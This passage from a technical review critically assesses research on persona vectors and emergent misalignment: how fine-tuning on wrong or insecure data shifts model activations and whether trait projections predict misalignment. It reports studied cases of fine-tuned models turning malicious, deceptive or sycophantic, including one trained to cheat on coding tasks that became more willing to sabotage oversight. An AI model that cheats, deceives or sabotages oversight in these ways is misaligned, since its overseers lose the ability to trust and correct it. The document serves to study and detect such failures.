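If $W$ writes into the residual stream, the adapter adds the vector $b$ scaled by $a \cdot x$, which depends on the input $x$. Suppose $a \cdot x$ is 2 for every token and $b$ is (0.6, 0.8). The adapter then adds (1.2, 1.6) to every activation, which is the same as steering along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 2.

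The equivalence fails if $b$ points away from the trait direction, or if $a \cdot x$ varies. If $a \cdot x$ is 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, the average shift is still (1.2, 1.6), but training has changed the model's behaviour on only half of them. With larger adapters and full fine-tuning, the shift can vary between prompts in far more ways.

Beckmann and Butlin don't measure whether real adapters work this way. They argue from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Beckmann and Butlin reason that examples of bad code can't plausibly teach a model new ways to be malicious about medicine, politics and dinner guests. They conclude that the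 weights must already contain this behaviour, and that the training must shift something that makes it accessible.

This makes a shared shift plausible, but its size or direction could still vary between prompts. Costa and Vicente cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that a prompt's distance from the training data predicted how harmful the fine-tuned model's response would be. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe models trained by Dubiński and colleagues that are misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts appear. For such a model, the average shift on neutral prompts could be close to zero. Researchers would find the problem only by measuring the shift separately for each prompt, including prompts that resemble the training data.

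### The correlation that Chen and colleagues reported

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors and measured how fine-tuning shifted models' activations along them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that the study found a "strong" correlation between this shift and the trait the fine-tuned model expressed, but give no coefficient. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data included maths problems with invalid solutions, which made the models more "evil" even though the problems contained nothing malicious.

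This correlation directly supports the fine-tuning claim, but it may not be specific to one trait, because persona vectors shift together during fine-tuning. Suppose three models have shifts of 1, 2 and 3 along the evil direction, shifts of 2, 4 and 6 along the sycophancy direction, and evil scores of 10, 20 and 30. The evil scores correlate perfectly with both shifts. Models in which one trait rose and another didn't are the most informative.

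### Training on increasingly wrong answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues followed up the observation about invalid maths by varying how wrong the training answers were. They asked a model for wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and they sorted the answers into five levels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level in each domain, and on correct answers as a control. They removed the instructions to be wrong from the training data, so it contained only questions and answers.

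The levels are only roughly graded. For a question about where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, the sample answer is Madrid at level 1, London at level 3, and at level 5 that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The level 5 answer is clearly more absurd than the other two, but it is hard to see why London is more wrong than Madrid.

Even so, in maths the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In every domain, the less the original model treated the answers as true, the more misaligned it became after training on them.

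To measure the shift, the researchers gave each fine-tuned model 50 neutral questions with no system prompt and projected its answers onto eight persona vectors. They divided each shift by the standard deviation of readings within a class so that shifts along different directions could be compared. The shifts were largest for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism in all four domains, and these shifts were larger when the training answers were more wrong.

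The training answers were short, confident and never hedged, and this style alone might raise the overconfidence reading. But the correct answers used for the controls followed the same style rules, so any drift beyond that of the controls must come from something other than style.

A bigger concern is that the readings come from the models' own answers. A model that has learned to state falsehoods may also state them in answer to neutral questions, and that false text could raise the dishonesty reading. The study gives some reason to suspect this, because the same three readings rose with how wrong the training data was when a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, read it before any fine-tuning. Having the original model read the fine-tuned models' answers would show how much of the drift comes from the text.

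The experiment also measures misalignment on unrelated questions, not dishonesty or overconfidence. It shows that the shift along three directions and the rate of misaligned answers both rise with the wrongness of the training data, but they could do so without either depending on the other. Comparing models trained on equally wrong data would be a stricter test, because differences in wrongness could no longer produce the correlation. The study's confidence intervals don't help with this problem, since they come from resampling the 50 questions, not from repeating the training.

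A second experiment in the same study did find a correlation between a probe reading and behaviour across models trained in the same way. For each of 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B knew, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, the researchers trained one model to assert the opposite. A truthfulness probe then scored true and false statements about the fact, and the gap between the two scores measured how much of the original belief had survived. Models that kept more of the original belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The higher figure seems to leave out one outlier, the model trained on a false claim about Pluto.

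With 12 models, 0.96 is strong evidence of an association. But it doesn't involve a trait direction, and it measures each model's state after fine-tuning rather than how much fine-tuning changed it. On this evidence, what matters is whether the model still represents the truth while denying it, and a shift along the dishonesty direction may not capture that.

### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

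The researchers who found these trait directions had all decided in advance which traits to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead made GPT-4o misaligned and then looked for what had changed most in its activations.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. The advice was either obviously or subtly wrong. As controls, they trained matching models on correct answers. They measured misalignment with 44 questions and counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

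To describe the change, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o and the nine models trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

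The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth. In pretraining text, it activates most on speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on attempts to break the model's safety rules by giving the model a new persona. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, and the researchers report that the increase on a single question can be enough to separate them.

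This result is partly circular, because the researchers picked the feature from a ranking of increases in some of the same models they then tested it on. If readings were unrelated to misalignment, about one feature in 48,620, or about 43 of the 2.1 million, would place all nine misaligned models above all nine aligned ones by chance. Adding the eight models trained on subtly wrong advice, which played no part in the ranking, brings the expected number of such features below one. The models resemble each other, so luck is likelier than this rough estimate suggests, but it probably isn't the main explanation.

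Two other results reduce the circularity. The ranking used only misaligned models, so it didn't guarantee that the feature would stay low in the controls. When the researchers repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. The most convincing test would use new kinds of training data, with the feature and a threshold fixed in advance.

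The feature's activation rises at a lower proportion of bad data than measured misalignment does. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad data, while the misalignment score stayed at 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, but the feature may instead respond to small changes that don't affect behaviour until something else changes too. Sampling many more answers from the models trained on 5% bad data would help distinguish these explanations, since 44 questions could easily miss a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers.

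A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test, and the toxic persona feature was more active in it. But on other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The feature accompanied worse behaviour, though not the kind the researchers had used to find it.

Some evidence suggests that different features track different kinds of change. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was also more active in the first group, while a feature for understatement was more active in the second. The sarcasm comparison used only one training run per dataset, and no single feature matched the full range of any model's misbehaviour.

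### One direction from several datasets

In the same year, Soligo and colleagues compared misaligned models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Beckmann and Butlin report that models trained on bad medical advice and on extreme sports recommendations had highly correlated misalignment directions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe the directions as nearly the same. This suggests that the shift reflects a general change more than the subject of the training data, as the constant-vector account would predict.

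A direction that comes from a misaligned model can't be tested on the shift that defined it. If we scale the shift (4, −1) from the earlier example to length 1 and use the result, (0.97, −0.24), as the misalignment direction, the shift has a projection of 4.12 onto that direction and a cosine of 1 with it. The cosine would be 1 even if the training had only made the model's answers shorter. The test becomes informative when the direction comes from one fine-tuned model and the shift comes from another, trained on different data.

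Fine-tuning on different datasets may shift activations in similar directions only because of what all fine-tuning has in common, so agreement between datasets needs a control. Suppose harmless fine-tuning shifts the mean activation by (3, 0), bad medical advice shifts it by (3, 1), and bad sports advice shifts it by (3, −1). The two harmful shifts have a cosine of 0.8 and seem to share a misalignment direction. After we subtract the harmless shift, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. The GPT-4o study included such a control, and its toxic persona feature separated models trained on bad advice from models trained on good advice in the same areas.

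### Training that lowers a trait

Most of this evidence comes from training that makes models worse. If projections track traits, a trait's projection should also fall when training removes that trait. Developers routinely remove traits with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or graders preferred.

In 2024, before the term "persona vector" existed, Lee and colleagues studied how preference training affects toxicity. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite that study as part of the evidence that a few directions can describe broad changes in behaviour. The study was one reason they expected to find such directions in GPT-4o.

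Sofroniew and colleagues compared a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after pretraining and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured activation along the same emotion vectors in both versions at the colon before the reply, so both had processed identical text.

After post-training, readings were higher for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lower for expressive ones such as "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". Across the emotion vectors, the changes on neutral questions had a correlation of 0.90 with those on emotionally difficult questions, although the changes were somewhat larger on the difficult questions.

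This is the most direct evidence so far for a nearly constant shift, but it isn't proof. A correlation doesn't measure differences in size, and each set of changes is an average over many prompts, so the shift could still vary a lot from one prompt to the next.

Another uncertainty is that this comparison reports cosines instead of projections, and a cosine can change when the projection doesn't. If training moves an activation from (1, 2) to (5, −1), its projection onto (0.6, 0.8) stays at 2.2, but its cosine with that direction falls from 0.98 to 0.43. A large change unrelated to emotion could therefore pull every reading towards zero, lowering positive readings and raising negative ones. This effect can't explain every change, because a strong "brooding" reading that was absent before training appeared on a question about the model's own retirement. Reporting projections as well would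 show how much of the general pattern comes from changes along the emotion directions.

The behavioural evidence is weaker, because a few pairs of replies can illustrate tracking but not establish it. In one pair, a user called the model perfect. The pretrained version said it was flattered, while the post-trained version said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The readings for "happy" and "jubilant" on that prompt were also lower after post-training. The fall in "spiteful" fits the idea that post-training reduces hostility, and a judge could test that idea by scoring both versions' replies to many prompts for hostility.

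The study measured one behaviour in both versions, which of two activities the model preferred. Preferences were similar except on misaligned and unsafe tasks, which the post-trained version preferred less. If the emotion readings track that change, they should have shifted most on those tasks.

### Whether the direction still means the same thing

Comparing two models along one direction assumes that the direction represents the same trait in both. Sofroniew and colleagues state this assumption and note that it is consistent with their results and with observations that the model's representations are stable across post-training.

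Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked directions over a much longer period of training. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, but the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. The similarity rose steadily after that, and most of the change came early.

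If the cosine between the old and new directions were 0.3, a model that moved 10 units along only the new direction would show a rise of just 3 along the old one. A short fine-tuning run probably causes much less rotation than this, because fine-tuning is usually far shorter than pretraining and neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors. The study repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes later in training, and found smaller changes.

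Some of the early difference may also be noise. At the earliest checkpoints, fewer of the model's responses showed the trait well enough to pass the filter, so each vector averaged fewer examples. Two noisy estimates of the same direction have a cosine similarity below 1. Extracting a vector from each half of one checkpoint's responses and comparing the two would show how much of the gap noise explains.

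The meaning of a trait can change along with its direction. As pretraining progressed, sadism became more common in the responses used for the evil vector, so later versions of the vector represent a somewhat different kind of evil. Sycophantic responses also changed, and a smaller share of them were merely indirect.

The early vectors could still steer the finished chat models, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues take as evidence that the same direction persists. The result suggests that later training keeps some of the old pathway, but not that ordinary activations still vary along the direction. Their finding that preference training suppressed evil and sycophancy has the same limit, because they measured how strongly the vectors steered the model, not where its activations lay.

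Researchers can check whether a direction has rotated by extracting it again after fine-tuning and projecting the activation shift onto both the old and new directions. This may fail if the model is badly misaligned, because it may no longer write enough good responses. Features from a sparse autoencoder can also stop fitting the model after fine-tuning. The OpenAI researchers expected theirs to work because their fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest that longer training may need tools that represent the original and fine-tuned models together.

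### A shift or a loss of range

Even if the trait direction stays fixed, the mean shift along it describes only part of what fine-tuning changes. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse, and it can happen with or without a shift towards a darker character.

The study tested four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, each in its original form and after training on insecure or secure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, it rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

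Fine-tuning on insecure code pushed the answers towards the extremes. For GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. Answers also became less repeatable. Across the four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so it seems that most of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning itself and that harmful data makes it somewhat worse.

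The pattern of answers is harder to explain as a simple move towards an evil persona. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to caring and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including caring and fairness. A push along an evil direction should have made their answers more like those of the toxic characters.

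To look for collapse in the activations, Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3-235B descriptions of 1,000 characters and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. They then calculated how many directions the variation between characters effectively used:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the main perpendicular directions of variation. With variances of 4, 4, 4 and 4, the participation ratio is 4, because all four directions contribute equally. With variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5, because most of the variance is along one direction. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts the mean but doesn't change the variances, so the ratio stays the same.

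In the last layer, the ratio fell 10.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. Researchers usually read trait directions in the middle layers, where the effect was small and uneven, so collapse is unlikely to account for much of the shift they measure there. Each condition also had only one training run, and the two runs could differ by a few points for unrelated reasons.

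Researchers can still confuse the two kinds of damage if they report only a mean. Suppose three characters have projections of −2, 0 and 2 on the hostility direction before training. If their projections are −1, 1 and 3 afterwards, every character has become more hostile by the same amount. If all three projections are 1 instead, the mean has also risen by 1, but the gentlest character has moved by 3 and the most hostile one has become milder. Measuring each character's projection separately would distinguish the two cases.

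## Predicting trait changes from the training data

Researchers can measure a fine-tuning shift only after training. In a stricter test, they pass the training data through the original model, project the activations onto trait directions, and predict how fine-tuning will change the model's behaviour. The fine-tuned model's own text can't affect the projections, because that model doesn't exist yet. If such predictions were reliable, developers could reject a bad dataset before training on it.

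### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to predict trait changes from the training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that their study found strong correlations between the projection of the training data onto these vectors and the resulting changes in behaviour, but doesn't give a coefficient.

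Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula, which they call the projection difference. For one training example, it is

$$p = v\cdot\left[h(x, y) - h(x, y')\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the training answer, $y'$ is the original model's answer to the same question, and $h$ is the activation when the original model processes the question and the answer. Averaging $p$ over the examples gives a value for the whole dataset.

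Fine-tuning changes little if the model already answers the way the data teaches, so the formula subtracts the average reading of the model's own answers. Suppose the answers in a maths dataset have an average dishonesty reading of 1.5, and the model's own answers to the same questions average 1.4. In a sports dataset, the training answers average −1.0 and the model's own answers −2.0. The maths data has the higher raw reading, but its projection difference is only 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the sports data.

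Kowal and colleagues also show what the formula assumes. They start from an influence function, which estimates how a little more training on one example would change a quantity of interest, in this case the projection on a test prompt. After they drop a correction for the curvature of the loss, the estimate simplifies in two steps:

$$v^\top M g \;\longrightarrow\; v^\top g \;\longrightarrow\; v^\top\left[h(x,y)-h(x,y')\right]$$

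The vector $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, and the matrix $M$ describes how a change in the activation on the training example carries over to the test prompt. The first step replaces $M$ with the identity matrix, which assumes that a change in the activation on one text shifts the activations on every other text by the same amount. This is close to assuming that fine-tuning adds one constant vector. The second step replaces $g$ with the difference between two activations, which is a looser approximation.

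The first assumption partly fails because fine-tuning tends to do less harm on prompts farther from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured distance from the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 settings, this distance had a mean rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. A single reading for a dataset therefore can't show which prompts will bring out the trait.

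### Filtering examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the projection difference by using it to choose which training examples to remove. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed maths solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and had a judge score it for evil or sycophancy. They also tested the raw projection, which does not use the model's own answers.

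Both projections worked well for evil on the opinions and medical data, where they beat ordinary influence functions. They were much less reliable on the maths data, where the raw projection sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The projection difference sometimes did well on the maths data, but was less reliable than gradient-based methods. This fits the assumption about $M$, since maths problems have little in common with the questions used to measure evil.

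In Qwen, the projection difference best predicted changes in sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the projection of the model's own answers helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic. In Llama, the raw projection often worked well without this subtraction.

Retraining makes this good causal evidence that projections can find influential examples. But each ranking only included examples from one dataset, so the test doesn't show whether projections can compare datasets on different subjects. A method that only recognised bad answers would also do fairly well, since half the examples were deliberately bad.

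Another test used OpenAssistant, a more realistic dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest raw projections gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. Some of this reduction may come from using less data, since the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data. The raw projection still gave the best overall results of the methods compared, and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, against about 20 minutes for influence functions.

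Xiao and Aranguri applied a related method to preference training. OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For each of the 378,341 pairs of answers in the training data, they took the model's activations from before preference training and subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the preferred answer's. They then ranked the pairs by how closely these differences matched the change in behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful replies by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut them by 78%.

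This shows that activations in the original model can identify the data responsible for a change. However, Xiao and Aranguri built their direction from prompts on which training had already changed the model's answers, so they did not predict the change before training.

### Twenty datasets of wrong answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared whole datasets, using 20 sets of wrong answers that covered five levels of wrongness in four domains. They passed each dataset through Qwen2.5-7B before any fine-tuning and calculated its mean projection onto each of eight persona vectors.

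Within each domain, the readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the dataset's wrongness level. For dishonesty, the rank correlation with wrongness level ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the four domains, with a median of 0.80. With five datasets per domain, a correlation of at least 0.80 would arise by chance about 7% of the time in any one domain, but correlations of at least 0.70 in all four are very unlikely to be due to chance.

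The results were much less consistent when the researchers pooled all 20 datasets and compared the readings with measured misalignment. The correlation was 0.05 for dishonesty, 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism.

The dishonesty reading had a correlation of 0.80 with how wrong the training answers were, and a pooled correlation of 0.05 with how misaligned the models became. Because these correlations have different targets, the difference cannot be attributed to pooling alone. Isolating the effect of pooling would require the correlation between the dishonesty reading and misalignment within each domain, which is probably positive, since misalignment also tended to rise with wrongness.

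Pooling the domains does cause a problem, though, because their baselines differ. The dishonesty reading for sports rose with wrongness but stayed below the average for the 20 datasets, so a filter that rejected only above-average datasets would accept even the most absurd sports answers. Differences between groups inflated the pooled correlation for opposed prompts, but here they hid a pattern present within each group.

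Subtracting the projections of the model's own answers might remove these baselines, as in the sports and maths example above. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used raw projections, so the 0.05 correlation doesn't test the projection difference. It does show that no single threshold on the raw dishonesty reading works for every subject.

The correlation of 0.78 for machiavellianism is more encouraging, but it is the highest of the three figures reported from a set of eight traits. The datasets also come from only four domains, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated datasets would. If the baselines for machiavellianism were higher in the domains that caused more misalignment, the correlation could disappear with different domains. Repeating the test on new domains, with machiavellianism chosen in advance, would show whether the correlation holds.

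### One false fact taught in two ways

In the same study's experiment on 12 false facts, the researchers taught each fact in two ways to avoid differences between domains. For each fact, they had Qwen3.6-27B write two sets of answers that asserted the same falsehood, such as that Remain won the Brexit referendum.

In the instructed version, the system prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, using the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. The researchers again removed the prompts before fine-tuning. Each version had a control that stated the true fact.

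The instructed version caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of test questions, and for 11 on another, with a tie on the twelfth. The gap was large for the facts about Pluto and mitochondria but almost zero for the one about the winner of a Nobel Prize.

The researchers then screened the data for seven of the facts, using the same eight traits and the original Qwen3.6-27B. Both false versions had higher readings than their true controls for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, while ordinary content filters flagged almost none of this data. The projections seem to have detected that the answers were false, but not how much misalignment they would cause. According to the main text, the two false versions had similar readings on every trait, with overlapping confidence intervals.

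Subtracting the model's own answers would not have helped here. If $y_1$ is the instructed answer to a question and $y_2$ is the immersive answer, the difference between their scores is

$$v\cdot[h(x,y_1)-h(x,y')] - v\cdot[h(x,y_2)-h(x,y')] = v\cdot[h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2)]$$

The model's own answer $y'$ cancels, so this result also applies to the projection difference.

The appendix qualifies the main result by comparing the two versions directly on the 70 question templates they share. This is a more sensitive test than checking whether two intervals overlap. For example, independent readings of 1.0 ± 0.2 and 1.3 ± 0.2 have overlapping intervals, but their difference is 0.3 ± 0.28, an interval that excludes zero.

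On this test, the instructed version had a higher sycophancy reading than the immersive version for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Its dishonesty reading was clearly higher for four facts and its manipulativeness reading for three. For evil and callousness, the less harmful immersive version had the higher reading on three facts each. A filter based on the evil vector would therefore sometimes have rejected the less harmful dataset.

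The sycophancy result may come from the wording. Under the instructed prompt, the model had to assert the claim and never qualify it, which could make its answers sound more compliant. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they can't distinguish this effect from a real sign of misalignment. A classifier given only word counts told the two versions apart with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.6% on a fact it wasn't trained on.

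That fall doesn't rule out wording as the explanation. If readings for individual answers are normally distributed, a gap of 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations means the sycophancy reading would identify the version with only about 55% to 61% accuracy. That is no better than the word counts do on a new fact. Better tests would be to have another model rewrite both sets of answers in one style, or to check whether the facts with the largest sycophancy gaps also had the largest misalignment gaps.

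### Surviving belief in the true fact

What did go with misalignment was how much of the original belief survived training. The researchers expressed the gap between the truthfulness probe's scores in standard deviations:

$$m = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated prompts}}$$

If the true statements have a mean score of 3, the false ones a mean of 1, and the standard deviation is 2, then $m$ is 1. A negative $m$ means the model represents the false claim as truer than the real fact.

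The correlations reported earlier between $m$ and misalignment, 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions, are for the instructed versions. For the immersive versions, the correlation was 0.80 after the researchers left out Pluto. Most of the immersive models had a negative $m$, so they had largely accepted the false claim. Misalignment also rose more slowly with $m$ in these models, so surviving belief doesn't explain the whole difference between the two versions.

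This measure can't screen data before training, because it requires the fine-tuned model. By that point, a developer could test the model for misalignment directly. Measuring $m$ early in a training run might give some warning, but the study reports it only at the end of training.

The original model's disbelief in the training answers can be measured before fine-tuning. In the experiment with graded wrong answers, the researchers measured it by comparing the probabilities Qwen3.6-27B gave to each wrong answer and to the correct one. Within each domain, the correlation between disbelief and later misalignment was above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on the other. On the first set, the relationship was also similar across domains, which was not true of the dishonesty reading. But disbelief can't distinguish the instructed and immersive versions, because both teach the same claim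 to the same model.

### When the data shows no sign of the trait

Training data can also change a model's preferences without containing anything a reader would connect with them. In subliminal learning, researchers give one copy of a model a preference, such as a love of owls, and have it write lists of numbers. A second copy fine-tuned on those lists acquires the same preference.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the original model's activations reveal the preference in advance. They used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave the first copy its preference through either a system prompt or steering. They had the original model read 512 lists from a steered copy and 512 of its own lists, written without a preference. Because the second set is the model's own answers, the difference between the mean activations on the two sets is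 essentially the projection difference.

This difference did not correlate with the direction for the animal. The gradients aligned with that direction in Gemma and more weakly in Llama, so replacing the gradient with an activation difference had lost the signal. When the preference came from a system prompt, neither activations nor gradients gave a usable signal. Even the gradients from steered copies were hard to interpret unless the researchers already knew which directions to check.

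Fine-tuning on these lists can change a preference with little movement along the direction that represents it. In Hadley and Gultepe's example, a love of cats, the model trained on lists from a steered copy shifted strongly along the cat direction. The model trained on lists from a prompted copy acquired the preference at least as well, but barely shifted along that direction until the last few layers.

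A similar effect might have occurred in the experiment on false facts, although number lists are an extreme case and a preference for cats is not a character trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also had a model write answers under a system prompt and then trained the same model on them. The system prompt may have left traces in the answers that projections can't detect. Having an unrelated model write both versions of the answers would test this, because subliminal learning generally requires the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to start from the same weights.

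### Reading the text instead

A dataset reading should also beat the simpler approach of having a language model read the data and predict the result. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions for such predictions. This Chen is not the one who led the persona vector study. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, by more than harmless training does.

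When the researchers asked leading language models for predictions directly, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.65. Their own method reached 0.801 on models and datasets it hadn't seen. It uses one model to search the dataset for harmful patterns and another to rate how coherently those patterns push towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how often each failure usually appears and how often the target model already shows it.

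The regression relied mostly on the highest coherence rating across all the failures, which measures how strongly the data pushes towards any kind of misbehaviour. This rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after training. This result suggests that much of the predictable change is general, so dataset readings for one trait also need directions for other traits as a control.

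*Alignment Forecasting* measures failures with multiple-choice questions. Filtering training data with its method improved models' scores on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The study doesn't test trait projections, because many of its target models are proprietary and their activations are unavailable. It is therefore still unknown whether projections add anything to a careful reading of the text.

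### What a dataset reading can rank

So far, projections are most useful for ranking answers to similar questions. Within one subject, they can pick out examples more likely to make a model evil or sycophantic, and rank datasets by how false their answers are. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which examples to inspect first.

The evidence doesn't support using a single threshold for datasets on different subjects, or predicting how misaligned a model will become. A low reading also doesn't show that a dataset is safe, because the reading covers only the chosen traits and can miss a preference that the data transmits.

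A stronger test would fine-tune one model on dozens of datasets from unrelated subjects, with the traits and the formula fixed in advance. It would compare how well trait changes are predicted by the projection difference, the raw projection, the original model's disbelief and a language model's assessment of the text. It would also include pairs of datasets that make the same claims but cause different amounts of misalignment, to show whether any of these measures detects more than false content.

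## Where readings and steering agree and disagree

A direction's reading and its steering effect are separate measurements, so they can disagree. A direction may track a trait, steer it, do both or do neither:

| Tracks the trait? | Steers it? | What this suggests about the model's own use of the direction | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model probably uses it, or something close to it, to produce the trait | One component of the direction gives the reading and another gives the steering effect |
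| Yes | No | It marks something that accompanies the trait, while later layers use other information | The trait is already near its maximum, or the push was too weak or too strong |
| No | Yes | It can produce the trait, but the model normally gets there another way | It barely varies on the test prompts, or another influence hides the correlation |
| No | No | There is no evidence that the model uses it | The method picked the wrong direction for a trait that the model does represent |

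Both columns are matters of degree, and an untested claim doesn't count as a "no". Many steering studies take no reading from the unsteered model, so we can't tell whether their directions track the trait.

### Emotions and preferences

The clearest agreement comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful to unsafe, and asked the model whether it would prefer activity A or B for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They took the letter with the higher probability as the model's choice and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

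Next, without steering, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words describing the activity. Across activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

To test steering, Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the descriptions of half the activities and repeated the choices, doing this for 35 vectors. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win about 77% after the gain and 15% after the loss. How well a vector's reading tracked preference had a correlation of 0.85 with how much the vector changed preference, so the readings predicted the steering effects well.

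These are stated choices from one model, and they don't show what it would do if given the activities. The readings also come from the words of the activity, and a description of fraud is hostile text whether or not the model would choose the activity. Adding the "hostile" vector to a description may change how the model interprets the activity. Later layers would still be using the direction, but to judge activities rather than to express hostility. Unsafe activities probably have both high "hostile" readings and low scores, so much of the −0.74 may come from differences between categories.

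The 35 vectors aren't 35 independent tests either. If the emotions differ mainly in how pleasant they are, and only pleasantness affects preference, then every vector's reading and steering effect will depend on its pleasant component, and the 0.85 will mostly reflect pleasantness. Comparing similarly pleasant emotions would show whether anything more specific affects preference. The steering pushes were also large, at half the average length of an activation.

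Galeone and colleagues found agreement with a much smaller push, though for output format rather than a trait. When they asked Gemma 2-2B for JSON, a data format, it always wrapped its answer in code markers. They took the difference between the output vectors for an opening brace and for the code marker. Projections onto this direction separated wrapped answers from clean ones, and adding the direction at 0.6% of the activation's length removed the wrapping every time. None of 100 random directions did so. The small push makes it less likely that steering worked through an unusual pathway, but the agreement is nearly guaranteed because the direction directly promotes the token that decides the outcome. A trait shows over many words, so no single token decides it.

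The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was also more active in misaligned models, and steering with it changed how misaligned the model was, although the researchers had selected it partly for its steering effect.

### Directions that read better than they steer

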